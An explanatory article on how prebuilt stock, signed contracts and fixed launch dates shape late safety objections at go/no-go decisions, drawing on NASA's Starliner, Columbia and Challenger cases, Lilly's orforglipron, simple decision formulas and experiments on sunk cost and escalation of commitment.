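# How finished production, signed contracts and fixed launch dates affect late safety objections

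## What has been committed by the time of a go/no-go decision?

Companies and public agencies often make the final decision on whether to launch a product after they have built it, sold it and announced a launch date. Safety concerns tend to come up at the same late stage. Psychologists, engineers and economists have studied how the earlier commitments affect those concerns, in fields including rockets, medicines, software and AI models.

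In an invented example, a company that makes electric room heaters has 40,000 of them in a warehouse, a contract to deliver them to a chain of shops by 1 October, and an advertising campaign that gives that date. On 20 September a tester reports that the safety switch, which should cut the power when the heater gets too hot, stuck in two of the sixty heaters in the final endurance test. On 24 September the managers meet to decide whether to ship the heaters.

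That meeting is the go/no-go point, the last formal decision on whether to launch, release or approve a product. The tester's report is a late objection, a safety concern raised at or shortly before that point. The company started its production line in June, while a certification laboratory was still examining the design. Making a product in quantity before anyone knows whether it will be approved is called at-risk production.

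By September the company has spent $3 million on design, tooling and manufacture. This is a sunk cost, because no later decision can recover it. Holding the heaters for six weeks to replace the switches would cost a further $400,000 in late-delivery penalties, storage and lost autumn sales. This is the cost of delay, which the company can still avoid. The shops have cleared shelf space and the call centre has trained its staff. The company has reached deployment readiness, meaning that the product, staff, customers and supply are in place and only permission to launch is missing.

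The other terms describe what people do in this position. The tester's supervisor changes "stuck" to "showed some variance" because he dislikes giving the directors bad news. This reluctance to report bad news to those who decide is called the mum effect. The production director gets the original figures anyway, reads them and does nothing, which is the deaf effect. Another manager says the heaters will ship unless the tester can show that a stuck switch starts fires. This is a reversed burden of proof, because the objector has to show that the product is unsafe when its makers ought to show that it is safe. If the company responds to the test by ordering another 20,000 heaters of the same design, that is escalation of commitment, which means continuing or increasing an investment after evidence that the course of action is failing. A manager shows the completion effect if they want to go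 ahead mainly because only loading the lorries remains, and would feel the same if the heaters had cost half as much.

### Who sits at the go/no-go point

Large projects pass several decision gates before the last one. According to *Exploration Systems Engineering*, a set of course slides on spacecraft projects, the people in charge at each gate can let the work continue, have the team redo part of it, or end the project.

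The programme manager usually sits on the board that makes the go/no-go decision, and often chairs it. *Flight Certification Approach for NASA's Space Launch System* (Kress, Bordelon and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US space agency certified its Moon rocket before the first flight in November 2022. The programme manager chaired the board that signed off the rocket ahead of the flight readiness review, and was also responsible for the programme's safety, schedule and resources. There is a case for this, because somebody has to weigh those things against each other, but it means that the person judging a late objection will also have to explain any delay. Some decisions are made by more senior officials. *NASA: Assessments of Major Projects* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that NASA's associate administrator approves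 projects over $2 billion.

An engineering authority is an engineer who has a say in the decision but reports outside the project. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the project does not fund the post, and the NASA centre's engineering management, not the project, signs the engineer's performance appraisal. The heater company's equivalent would be a chief engineer whose bonus does not depend on meeting the October date.

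A regulator makes the final decision on medicines and many other products the public uses. It owns none of the stock, and it can change the date of its decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had offered the drug company Eli Lilly a review of one to two months for its weight-loss pill orforglipron, but then pushed its target date back to 10 April 2026, as Fierce Pharma reported in *Lilly's prelaunch inventory of oral GLP-1 candidate swells*.

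Customers may take part too. Under NASA's policy on launch services, the manager who chairs the review of the launch vehicle also arranges for the spacecraft's owner to attend. A customer can want a product badly enough to become less cautious, even though it has the most to lose if the product is bad. NASA was the customer for Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for taking astronauts to the International Space Station. The capsule lost several thrusters on its first crewed flight in June 2024. In February 2026, NASA published an investigation of the flight and conceded that its aim of having two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

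### Stock, contracts and dates

Three kinds of commitment can be in place by then, and each makes a different thing expensive.

Prebuilt capacity is whatever the maker has produced, equipped or staffed before permission arrives. It costs money while it stands idle, and more if permission never comes. In a recent and very large example, Lilly's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company had already made "billions of doses" of orforglipron. Lilly had not yet submitted the drug to US regulators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly Makes Billions of Weight-Loss Pills Before US Approval* (2025). Its stock of unlaunched products, mostly orforglipron, grew from $548 million at the end of 2024 to $1.5 billion a year later. The company had a decent reason to build stock early, because its earlier injectable drugs had run short and other firms had moved in with copies. Lilly recorded the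 stock as an asset, which a refusal would have turned into a loss. It does this when "future commercialization is probable", according to an annual report quoted in Pharma Manufacturing's *Eli Lilly undertakes 'significant' manufacturing expansion initiatives to shore up supply*.

The maker does not always carry this risk. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed*, the US government supported the manufacture of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 before testing was complete, so that distribution could begin as soon as the FDA found one safe and effective. By mid-October, the government had committed more than $10 billion to the development or manufacture of six candidates, by GAO's count. Because public money supported production, a company had less to lose from a refusal than Lilly did.

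Signed contracts are enforceable promises to deliver, buy or pay. They set financial penalties for lateness and determine who bears the expense. NASA hired Boeing in 2014 at a fixed price of $4.2 billion, so Boeing bore most of the overrun on Starliner, more than $2 billion by 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). A contract can also bind the buyer. NASA's inspector general found that the agency had authorised further Boeing flights that were not certain to take place, and questioned $127.9 million in payments for that reason.

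A fixed date is a day after which the launch is worth less or somebody has broken a promise. For the heater, it is the start of cold weather. For a Mars probe, it depends on the alignment of Earth and Mars, which recurs about every 26 months. Often the date is only a promise, but breaking it has consequences. According to GAO, NASA has to report to committees in both houses of Congress when a milestone on a major project looks likely to slip six months or more past its baseline.

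A launch date can also put pressure on people when it keeps moving. The NASA investigation found that, in the five years before Starliner's crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch, a finding highlighted in The Space Review's *We failed them*. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. By June 2026, NASA and Boeing were committed to another flight without a clear timeline, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

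### Sunk cost, cost of delay and readiness

People at a go/no-go meeting tend to treat these commitments as one, with some phrase like "we've come too far to stop". Lilly's pill is a good case for distinguishing them.

The money Lilly had spent making the pills by the spring of 2026 was a sunk cost. It was the same whether the FDA approved the drug, rejected it or delayed the decision, so it had no bearing on which outcome was best, though many experiments suggest that people let such spending sway them. The cost of delay was the sales that Lilly would lose or put off by waiting. Analysts' forecasts gathered by S&P Global (2026) put orforglipron's 2026 revenue at about $1.6 billion, or roughly $180 million a month over the nine months or so left after an April approval. This figure is rough, since sales of a new drug start low and climb, and revenue is not profit. But the loss is real, and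 a sensible decision-maker would count it and calculate how much extra risk it could justify.

Confusion usually starts with the stock, because it involves both sunk costs and possible costs of delay. The money spent making the pills is gone whatever is decided. But if some of the pills would expire during a delay, their lost value is a cost of delay, because that amount depends on the decision.

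Deployment readiness is a condition that raises the cost of delay, since trained staff and booked transport cost money while they wait. People can also easily mistake it for evidence of safety, perhaps because organisations check both in the same series of meetings and call both "ready". NASA's operational readiness review checks whether hardware, software, personnel and procedures are ready for operations. In the process that Kress and colleagues describe, a separate certificate covers whether the design meets its requirements. They add that on the Moon rocket, as in most development programmes, several of these processes ran at the same time. Crews and procedures can therefore be ready while part of the case for the design is unfinished. The heater company was in that position from June.

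### What can happen to a late objection

Some people never raise their objections. The tester may see the switch stick, think about the lorries, and write "pass". An objection that nobody raises leaves no record, so investigators have to ask about it, and even then they mostly learn about the general climate for dissent. The team that examined the Starliner flight conducted 66 interviews and concluded that over-optimistic presentations had discouraged dissent. One person said that holding an opposing position felt like "pushing a rock uphill". These findings show that objecting was hard, but not how many people gave up. Much of the testimony also concerns the arguments after the launch over how to bring the crew home.

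Other objections stop partway up the hierarchy. After a piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003, a group of engineers who were worried about the landing gear arranged simulations on their own initiative. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that their concerns "never reached the managers" who had control of the flight. The shuttle broke up on re-entry and its crew of seven died. The mum effect doesn't explain all of this. The team assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but it sent the request through an engineering department instead of the channel for missions in progress, and managers thought the pictures were merely something engineers would like to have. The Board also blamed the managers for "not asking or listening", and found that they had required engineers to prove the shuttle unsafe. All this happened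 during a flight, so the case illustrates the routes an objection can take but provides little evidence about the effect of a launch date.

A third possibility is that the people in charge hear the objection and reclassify the fault as an acceptable risk. This is often legitimate. No rocket flies with zero risk, and one of the two stated aims of the Moon rocket's certification was to communicate the remaining risk. It goes wrong when they reclassify the fault without learning anything new about it. Tests before Starliner's first flight in 2019 showed that its thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. Thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. Investigators found that NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", and five thrusters failed on that flight as Starliner approached the station.

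The managers may also order a partial fix. The heater company could put a warning label on the box, or replace the switches from one batch without finding out why they stuck. Isaacman said the inquiries into Starliner's earlier flights often stopped short of the direct cause, and either treated the problem with a fix or accepted it as an unexplained anomaly. According to Aerospace America, he added that the diagnosis itself was sometimes incorrect. An objection can be harder to reopen after a partial fix than after a plain refusal, because the record already shows a corrective action.

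Some objections succeed, and Starliner again provides examples. Stuck valves stopped the attempts to launch its second test flight in 2021, and in 2024 NASA decided to bring the capsule home empty. The 2024 decision was a go/no-go decision about a return, made with the astronauts already in orbit. Russ DeLoach, NASA's head of safety, told The Space Review that when officials asked whether they had enough data for a good decision, most people answered, "No, we need a little more work." Officials said afterwards that the final decision was unanimous and the debate not especially heated, but the interviews published in 2026 describe yelling in meetings. Both accounts may be accurate, since the process lasted all summer.

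Much of the evidence on this comes from accident inquiries, which are a biased sample. They seldom examine objections that managers rightly dismissed, or objections that managers upheld over a fault that did not exist.

### Why concerns arise late in well-run projects

Often nobody could have raised a late objection earlier, so its lateness alone doesn't show that somebody failed to speak up. If the heater's switch sticks in one heater out of thirty, a test of three prototypes would miss the fault about 90% of the time, because the chance that all three work is (29/30)³. A test of sixty heaters would catch it about 87% of the time. But sixty heaters that represent what customers will get can only come off the production line, so the company has to commit to production before it can run the test that might give it a reason to stop.

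Other faults lie in how the parts work together, so they can't be found until the parts exist. *NASA Acquisitions*, an entry on GAO's list of high-risk federal programmes, describes integration and test, when engineers assemble the whole system and try it out, as the phase that "often reveals unforeseen challenges". Kress and colleagues report something similar with the Moon rocket, where conditions that came up during integration weakened the planned protections against known hazards, and the team had to assess the risk again. Schedules do not always leave room for such problems. In 2012 the James Webb Space Telescope's schedule had 14 months of spare time, but GAO expected only seven to be available for the last three of five rounds of integration and testing.

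A safety problem can emerge only days before a planned launch. On 28 May 2026 Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on its pad in Florida during a static-fire test, in which the engines burn while the rocket stays clamped down. The company had planned to launch as soon as 4 June. It later traced the explosion to the main oxygen valve of one engine, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026). The test was an expensive way to expose the fault, but it could hardly have come much earlier because it needs a complete rocket on a pad.

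The concern about heat in Starliner's thrusters was on record before 2019 and still unresolved in 2024. By then the capsule was finished, a contract was in place, and a crew was waiting for an answer.

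## When is it rational to accept more risk because a product is ready?

Suppose one company decides not to build a product because it sees a 40% chance that the product will fail badly. Another company has already built the same product, sees the same risk, and launches. Both decisions can be correct, even though the second looks like the sunk cost fallacy, because only the first company would still have to pay for production.

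### Before and after production

Let V be the value of a successful launch, K the cost of production, p the probability of failure and L the loss from failure. L covers the whole difference between success and failure, including lost sales. A launch is then worth V − pL on average. A company that has not built anything yet should go ahead if that is more than K, which means:

p < (V − K)/L

Once the company has built the product, K is a sunk cost. If it cancels, it gets only R, the resale value of what it has built. It should launch if V − pL is more than R:

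p < (V − R)/L

If V = 150, K = 100 and L = 200, in millions of dollars, the company should accept a risk of up to 25% before production. Afterwards, the limit rises to 75% if nobody will buy the stock (R = 0), or 45% if the company could sell it for $60 million (R = 60). A 40% risk is therefore too high before production but acceptable afterwards in either case.

The limit goes up because the company no longer has to pay for production. The money it already spent makes no difference, so if it had got the same stock for free, its limit would still be 75%. The limit also depends on what the company could otherwise get for the stock. Lilly could hardly have sold billions of unapproved pills to anyone else, so its R was probably close to zero, while the heater company could at least sell the parts.

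The first formula assumes that the company will learn nothing more about the risk before the launch, but it often will, because some tests need a finished product. Say there is a 30% chance of a fault, and a test on the finished product is certain to reveal it. If the company launches without the test, it loses 10 on average (150 − 60 − 100). If it runs the test and scraps the stock if it finds the fault, it gains 5 on average (70% of 150, minus 100). At-risk production can therefore be a sensible way to learn about the risk, but only if the company really would scrap the stock.

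### Launching now or waiting

Both limits come from a choice between launching and scrapping. At most go/no-go points the company can also wait, find the fault and fix it. Launching now costs pL on average, and waiting costs D, the cost of delay. If the delay is certain to find and fix the fault, the company should wait when pL > D, or:

p > D/L

With L = 200 and D = 2, the company should delay the launch if the risk is above 1%. With D = 20, it should delay only if the risk is above 10%. A tester's report of a 5% risk should therefore stop the first launch but not the second, even though the product and the evidence are the same. Deployment readiness legitimately affects the decision mainly by increasing D.

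Checks are seldom perfect. If the check would find the fault only half the time, waiting saves half as much, and the limits double to 2% and 20%. The vaguer a late objection is, the less likely a short delay is to resolve it, so the case for delay is weaker even if the danger is just as great.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on what managers compare launching with. A 40% risk passes the test for launching a finished product instead of scrapping it. But the expected loss is 80, so the company should wait if a delay that fixes the fault costs less than 80. A manager who presents the choice as "launch or write it all off" leaves out the option of delay, and can make a very large risk look acceptable.

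For the heater company, D was $400,000. If a recall and lawsuits would cost it $20 million, it should wait whenever the risk of them is above 2%. Two of sixty switches stuck, which suggests that about 1,300 of the 40,000 heaters have a bad switch. The chance of a serious fire in those 1,300 homes is very unlikely to be below 2%, so the company should replace the switches.

### Harm to other people

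So far L has included only the company's own loss. Suppose a failure would do 1,000 of damage, of which the company would bear 200 and its customers and bystanders the rest. With D = 20, the limit should be 2%, but the company's own limit is 10%. At a risk of 5%, waiting would cost 20 and prevent an average loss of 50. Even with correct arithmetic and no attachment to past spending, the company launches, because it would bear only 10 of the 50.

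Courts can close some of this gap by making companies pay for the harm they do, but a company can't pay more than it has. The legal economist Shavell (2005) argues that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take part in risky activities too often. His model is about individuals, but he expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms. Insurance is only a partial remedy. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) gives the example of somebody with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of liability cover. Seven-tenths of the premium goes on damages that this person would never have had to pay, so it can be rational to go without. People who do insure may take less care unless the insurer can watch them closely.

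Heavy spending on production can make this worse. A company that has turned most of its cash into unsaleable stock has less for a court to take, so its own L is smaller and its limit is higher. Past spending then affects the rational decision, but only by changing what the company has left. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that responding to sunk costs can be rational because of financial constraints, reputation or the information that past spending conveys.

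Outsiders can lose from a delay too. If people are waiting for a medicine, the total loss from delay might be 100 instead of 20, and the right limit goes back up to 10% (100/1,000). The company would then reach the right answer by luck, because it left out most of the losses from both delaying and going ahead. A company that gets little of its product's benefit could be too cautious.

### What is left as bias

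Once the company has spent K, any weight it still gives to K is sunk-cost bias. A manager who hates waste might treat cancellation as costing an extra 20 because the company has spent 100. With R = 60, his limit would be 55% when it should be 45%. If production had cost only 50, the same habit would give him a limit of 50%, while the correct limit would still be 45%. One can therefore detect the bias by changing only K and seeing whether the decision changes.

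The effect of past spending is easy to isolate in a laboratory but hard to isolate in a company, because companies spend more on projects from which they expect more. Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, avoided this problem by studying mergers in which the buyer paid with a fixed number of its own shares. In these deals, stock market movements between the agreement and completion change the price in dollars. The buyer has already committed itself, so the change does not reflect how much it wanted the business. Guenzel compared deals from the same year and found that buyers were less likely to sell the business later if the market had pushed up the price. Going from the lower to the upper quartile of these price changes cut the rate of later sales by 8 to 9%. Market movements after completion, which did not affect the price, had no such effect.

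This is good evidence that chief executives give some weight to K in deals with a median cost of $99 million. But it concerns the sale of businesses, and the effect may differ in size when someone's safety is at stake.

Some economists defend attention to past spending as a kind of memory. *Mnemonomics* (2011) accepts that a rational person with unlimited memory would ignore sunk costs, but proposes that the bias comes from limits on how people process information. A manager who has forgotten the original case for a project might reasonably think, "We wouldn't have spent 100 on this unless it looked valuable." That is a fair inference about V, but it is a poor answer to a late objection, because the people who approved the spending in June could not have known that a switch would stick in September.

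Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie offer a different defence, summarised by IESE, a Spanish business school. They suggest that people often have no settled preference between two options and can reasonably stick with the one they picked for the sake of consistency. This seems right when nothing has changed since the choice, but a new safety finding changes what is known about the options.

### Commitment on purpose

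The company in these examples may have chosen D and R itself, perhaps to make the launch harder to stop.

The idea that people can gain by limiting their own options goes back at least to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. He can now truthfully tell the seller that a higher price isn't worth it to him, and the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

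A company can do the same to its own safety department by signing a contract with a penalty of 18 for late delivery, which raises D from 2 to 20. A 5% risk would have justified a delay before the contract but no longer does, and the managers can truthfully say that waiting costs too much. They may have signed only to win the customer, and, as Schelling admits, an observer can seldom tell a deliberate commitment from an inadvertent one.

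He also points out that such contracts have a weakness, because the seller of the house can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. A late-delivery penalty is similar, because it moves money from the company to the customer. If lateness does the customer no real harm, the delay still costs the two of them only 2 in total, and the right limit is still 1%. A customer who would suffer from a failure has good reason to waive the penalty, if somebody tells them about the fault.

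Factories are harder to undo than contracts. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, studied how an established firm can use its early decisions to influence what a possible competitor expects. If the firm has already paid for a large plant, that money no longer counts towards the cost of each extra unit, so the firm will want to produce more. The competitor foresees low prices and may stay away. Earlier work by Spence had shown firms holding idle capacity as a deterrent, but Dixit traced that result to a flaw in the equilibrium, according to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business. To deter entry, a threat has to be one that the firm would want to carry out when the time came.

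Low resale value can also strengthen a newcomer. *Are Sunk Costs a Barrier to Entry?* (Cabral and Ross, 2007) models a new firm that recovers part of its entry cost, equivalent to R, if it gives up. The newcomer is usually worse off if it can recover less, but below a certain point it has so little to gain by leaving that the established firm stops trying to drive it out. The paper's example is Archer Daniels Midland, which entered the market for lysine, an animal feed additive, with a plant three times the size of the next largest in the world. It used the spare capacity to persuade its rivals to fix prices, until the US Department of Justice prosecuted it.

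By the same logic, a company that builds specialised equipment with no resale value raises its own limit from 45% to 75% in the earlier example. This may not sway a regulator. A rival gives way because fighting is unprofitable, but a regulator loses no money by refusing permission. It will give way only if it takes into account losses to the company, its workers or its customers. A regulator can also bind itself, as Schelling's American negotiators do when Congress fixes their position by law, which strengthens their hand. If both sides commit themselves this way, the company may end up with a finished product that it can't sell.

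*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed, so that by the time they challenged the licence there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Finishing a half-built plant costs less than building one from nothing, so even a perfectly rational authority should accept somewhat more risk from it. Arkes and Blumer call the executive's reasoning irrational because sunk costs are irrelevant, but his plan could work even on an authority that ignores sunk costs. Authorities therefore have good reason to ask their safety questions before construction starts.

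### Managers with reputations to protect

A more serious objection to calling every such decision a fallacy is that the manager may be acting rationally in his own interest. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, built a model in which nobody is biased and managers still continue with bad projects. A manager chooses between two projects, and only one suits the conditions. Talented managers are more likely to know which one at the start. The others find out halfway through, and if they switch, future employers can see that they found out late.

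The manager compares J, what he gains now by switching, with F, the future pay he expects to lose by it. J is the difference in value between a good and a bad result, times the increase in the chance of a good one, minus the cost of switching. If the difference is 100 and switching raises the chance from 30% to 60% at a cost of 10, J is 20. If F is 25, he will carry on with the wrong project.

In this model, the error disappears if employers can see everything the manager sees, or if his reputation, good or bad, is so firm that one decision won't change it. Kanodia and colleagues suggest that with more stages, a late switch would damage his reputation more than an early one, because late discovery reflects worse on him. The most money has also been spent by the late stages, so to an outsider his reluctance to switch would look just like sunk-cost bias.

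Continuing protects the manager's pay at the owners' expense. In the model he owns the business at first, so he bears the loss from his own mistake. In a large company shareholders and customers bear most of it, so a much smaller threat to his reputation would be enough to make him continue. A delayed launch is visible at once, but a fault may take years to show up in use, and the manager may have left by then. *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) models chief executives who hide an earlier error by continuing to invest, and leave before the outcome becomes public.

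The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers are hiding what they know, a company can help by letting more people see the test results. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) supports this with an experiment in which unequal information played a key part in when people escalated their commitment. If managers hate waste, letting more people see the results may not be enough.

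Guenzel's study of mergers offers some evidence on whether the cause is career concerns or psychology. The effect of the purchase price shrank by 30 to 50% after the chief executive who made the deal left, which fits either explanation. But Guenzel found no sign that the effect came from younger chief executives, who have more of a career to protect. That points towards psychology, at least in those deals.

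### Who estimates the probability?

The formulas depend on p, and people at a go/no-go meeting may disagree widely about its value. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, collected estimates after the space shuttle Challenger broke up during its launch in 1986. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. For failure of the main engines, NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000, NASA engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

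These differences are much larger than the effect of readiness. Raising D from 2 to 20 moved the limit by a factor of ten, but the estimates for the shuttle differ by a factor of a thousand. If D is 2 and the total loss is 1,000, the limit is 1 in 500. The Marshall engineers' figure would then justify a delay, but Rocketdyne's would be far too low. Somebody who wants to launch can avoid arguing about sunk costs by getting the meeting to accept a low enough p.

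The estimates roughly follow people's stakes, with the independent consultant at one end and management at the other. This doesn't prove that the stakes caused the differences, since managers also knew less about the engines. The objector's figure doesn't deserve automatic trust either, because an engineer may be blamed for a failure but not for a delay. Estimates of D have the same problem, because the people who estimate lost sales often want to make those sales.

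A record of successful flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. Even if the risk was 1 in 100 each time, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed. Feynman got a better estimate by also looking at ground tests of the engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the risk from known problems that nobody had solved.

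The standard of evidence can also weaken while the formula stays the same. NASA originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. For one set of turbine blades, it ended up with a limit of 1,375 seconds, the point at which inspectors had already found a crack.

Past spending may even bias the estimate of p. Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the chance that a new aircraft would be a financial success. The average estimate was 41% among those who read that their company had nearly finished developing it, and 34% among those who read that work had not begun. A manager with that bias could apply every formula here correctly and still launch too often.

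## What do experiments on escalation of commitment show?

Psychologists have looked for escalation of commitment since the 1970s, usually by describing a troubled project to people and asking whether they would put more money into it. Most participants have been students, and few stood to lose anything.

### Responsibility for a bad decision

In 1976 Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive at a company with two divisions. Some of them chose which division would get $10 million for research, while the others read that a different executive had already chosen. They all learned how the chosen division had done since, and then split a further $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million, compared with about $9 million from those who had inherited the same bad choice. Staw argued that people put more money into a bad decision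 to justify having made it.

Later researchers have had trouble replicating this result. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), by Białek and colleagues, reports no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. A 2022 attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results, according to *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page in FORRT's public record of replications. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support. Personal responsibility may matter in some circumstances, but it is an unreliable basis for predicting what managers will do.

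### The nearly finished aircraft

Arkes and Blumer found that students overrated the prospects of a nearly finished aircraft. They also asked students whether the company should finish it. In their scenario, an airline company has invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar can't detect. When the project is 90% complete, another firm starts selling one that radar can't detect and that is much faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would spend the last 10% of the funds. Another 60 students read a version in which work had not begun and an employee suggested spending the last $1 million of the research budget on such a plane. Ten of them (17%) agreed.

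The gap is large, but the two groups did not face the same choice. The first could get a $10 million plane for about $1 million more, while the second may have expected $1 million to buy a cheap and inferior plane. To address this, Arkes and Blumer reran the second version with $10 million in place of $1 million, and again only ten of 60 agreed. But this group would have had to spend ten times as much from then on as the first group. Some of the 41 students may have reasonably thought that $1 million was a good price for the plane. To isolate the sunk cost, Arkes and Blumer would have needed a group that could get the $10 million plane for $1 million without having already paid the rest.

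Two of their simpler experiments avoid the difficulty. In one, students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more, and then noticed that both were on the same weekend. More than half (33 of 61) chose Michigan. The other took place at a university theatre, where the ticket seller gave discounts at random to some people buying season tickets. Buyers who paid the full $15 used an average of 4.1 tickets over the first five plays, while those who got $2 or $7 off used about 3.3. Over the last five plays, the difference was no longer significant. Only 54 people took part, but they spent real money and didn't know that anyone was studying them.

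In the ski trip experiment, students who had learned about sunk costs that term, in lectures and in their textbook, chose Michigan about as often as students who had never taken an economics course.

### Money spent or work completed?

In the aircraft story, the company has spent most of the money and done most of the work, so either fact could be swaying people. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, separated the two. They told 582 business students about a company with a $10 million budget for developing a material to hide submarines from sonar. The amount spent was $1 million, $5 million or $9 million, and the engineers' estimate of progress was 10%, 50% or 90%, in every combination. Some students got only one of these figures, or neither. All the students then said how likely they were to authorise the next $1 million.

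Participants' average answer rose from 60% when the project was one-tenth complete to 64% when it was half complete and 72% when it was nine-tenths complete. The amount spent made no significant difference.

A second experiment, with 226 students and the radar-proof plane, gave a starker result. When the company had already spent $1 million, the average likelihood of authorising the next million was 40% if the plane was 10% complete and 59% if it was 90% complete. When the company had spent $9 million, the figures were 39% and 58%. The likelihood rose by 19 percentage points with completion but did not rise with the amount already spent.

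One apparent sunk-cost effect in Conlon and Garland's first experiment disappeared in their second, when they made the amounts left to spend equal. In the first experiment, they asked students about spending all the money left in the budget. Students who had already spent $9 million were much more willing than those who had spent $1 million (60% against 37%), but they also had only $1 million left to spend, compared with $9 million for the others.

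Garland and Conlon later repeated the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students in *Too Close to Quit* (1998). They report overwhelming support for the importance of completion and no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect, so this finding isn't limited to American undergraduates.

Some of the combinations of budget spent and progress made were odd, as Conlon and Garland admit. A project that has used 90% of its budget but is only 10% complete suggests terrible management, which is a good reason to stop. Such combinations might have hidden a real sunk-cost effect.

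The other reason is that the next million might complete a plane that is 90% built but would barely advance one that is 10% built. Conlon and Garland regard the completion effect as no more rational than the sunk-cost effect, but some of their students may just have been considering the remaining cost. The experiments clearly show that people respond to completion, though not how much of that response is a mistake.

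### How large is the effect?

Researchers have pooled the experiments on sunk cost several times. Wang and Keil (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger in scenarios about IT projects. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, used 100 results and found a moderate effect, with an average difference of 0.50 standard deviations between people with high sunk costs and those with low or no sunk costs.

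Roth and colleagues also split the results by type of decision. The effect was 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about whether to put more into an unfinished project, though the difference was not statistically significant. An effect of 0.44 means that a person picked at random from the group with the higher sunk cost would be keener to continue than one picked from the other group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Past spending therefore shifts many decisions a little, and many people resist it.

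Some of the 0.44 effect that Roth and colleagues report may be due to project completion rather than sunk cost. They acknowledge that they could not separate sunk cost from other causes of escalation, and in several well-known experiments the money spent and the work completed rose together. Their result may therefore not contradict Conlon and Garland, who found no sunk-cost effect.

For tickets and similar purchases, the effect of the price faded with time after payment, but for unfinished projects, the effect of the first investment was stronger when the later decision came after a long delay. Roth and colleagues suggest that people count the elapsed time as an investment too. This is discouraging for products that take years to develop, though few results came from outside the laboratory, and only three samples were of non-students used to economic decisions.

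Effort already spent may make people more likely to continue, as money does. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) found that when continuing would take a lot more effort, people were more likely to continue after a large mental effort than after a small one. It is less clear whether lost time has a weaker effect than lost money. Petrov and colleagues repeated an experiment on this question, and Chambers (2023) reviewed the results in *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker*.

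Researchers have proposed many causes of escalation besides sunk cost. In the meta-analysis *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) reviewed many of them and compared the theories behind them. In *The psychology of project termination*, Meyer (2013) counted 34 proposed causes and noted that researchers had studied sunk cost, self-justification and completion far more than the others.

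Meyer's experiment shows how easily a researcher can overestimate escalation. He asked 482 people with some project experience about a project that was running late and over budget, and 64% chose to continue it. The project was supposed to cost $25 million and return $32.5 million, a 30% gain. Its total cost had risen to $33.5 million, so it would lose money overall, and Meyer treats continuing as an error caused by optimism.

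But the total includes money already spent. In the latest of his five versions, the company has spent $27.5 million and could recover $14 million by stopping. Finishing would cost another $6 million and bring in $32.5 million, so the company would be $12.5 million better off continuing, unless it had a much better use for the money. Even in the earliest version, with $5 million spent, it would gain $1.5 million by continuing. Many of the 64% may therefore have calculated correctly.

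### Why people carry on

Staw's explanation, self-justification, implies that the people who approved a project should be the most reluctant to stop it. The replications are weak, and some experiments also show people escalating commitments that others made. When Arkes and Blumer described the aircraft project as belonging to a company called Acme, without casting the reader as president, 37 of 58 students (64%) still wanted to finish the plane. When students were cast as president, 85% did, so responsibility may add something. In their second experiment, Conlon and Garland told some students that they were newly hired consultants and the company's president had made the original investment. How close the project was to completion influenced these students as much as it did the others. Conlon and Garland suspect, though, that reading a short story in a classroom doesn't make anyone feel very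 responsible.

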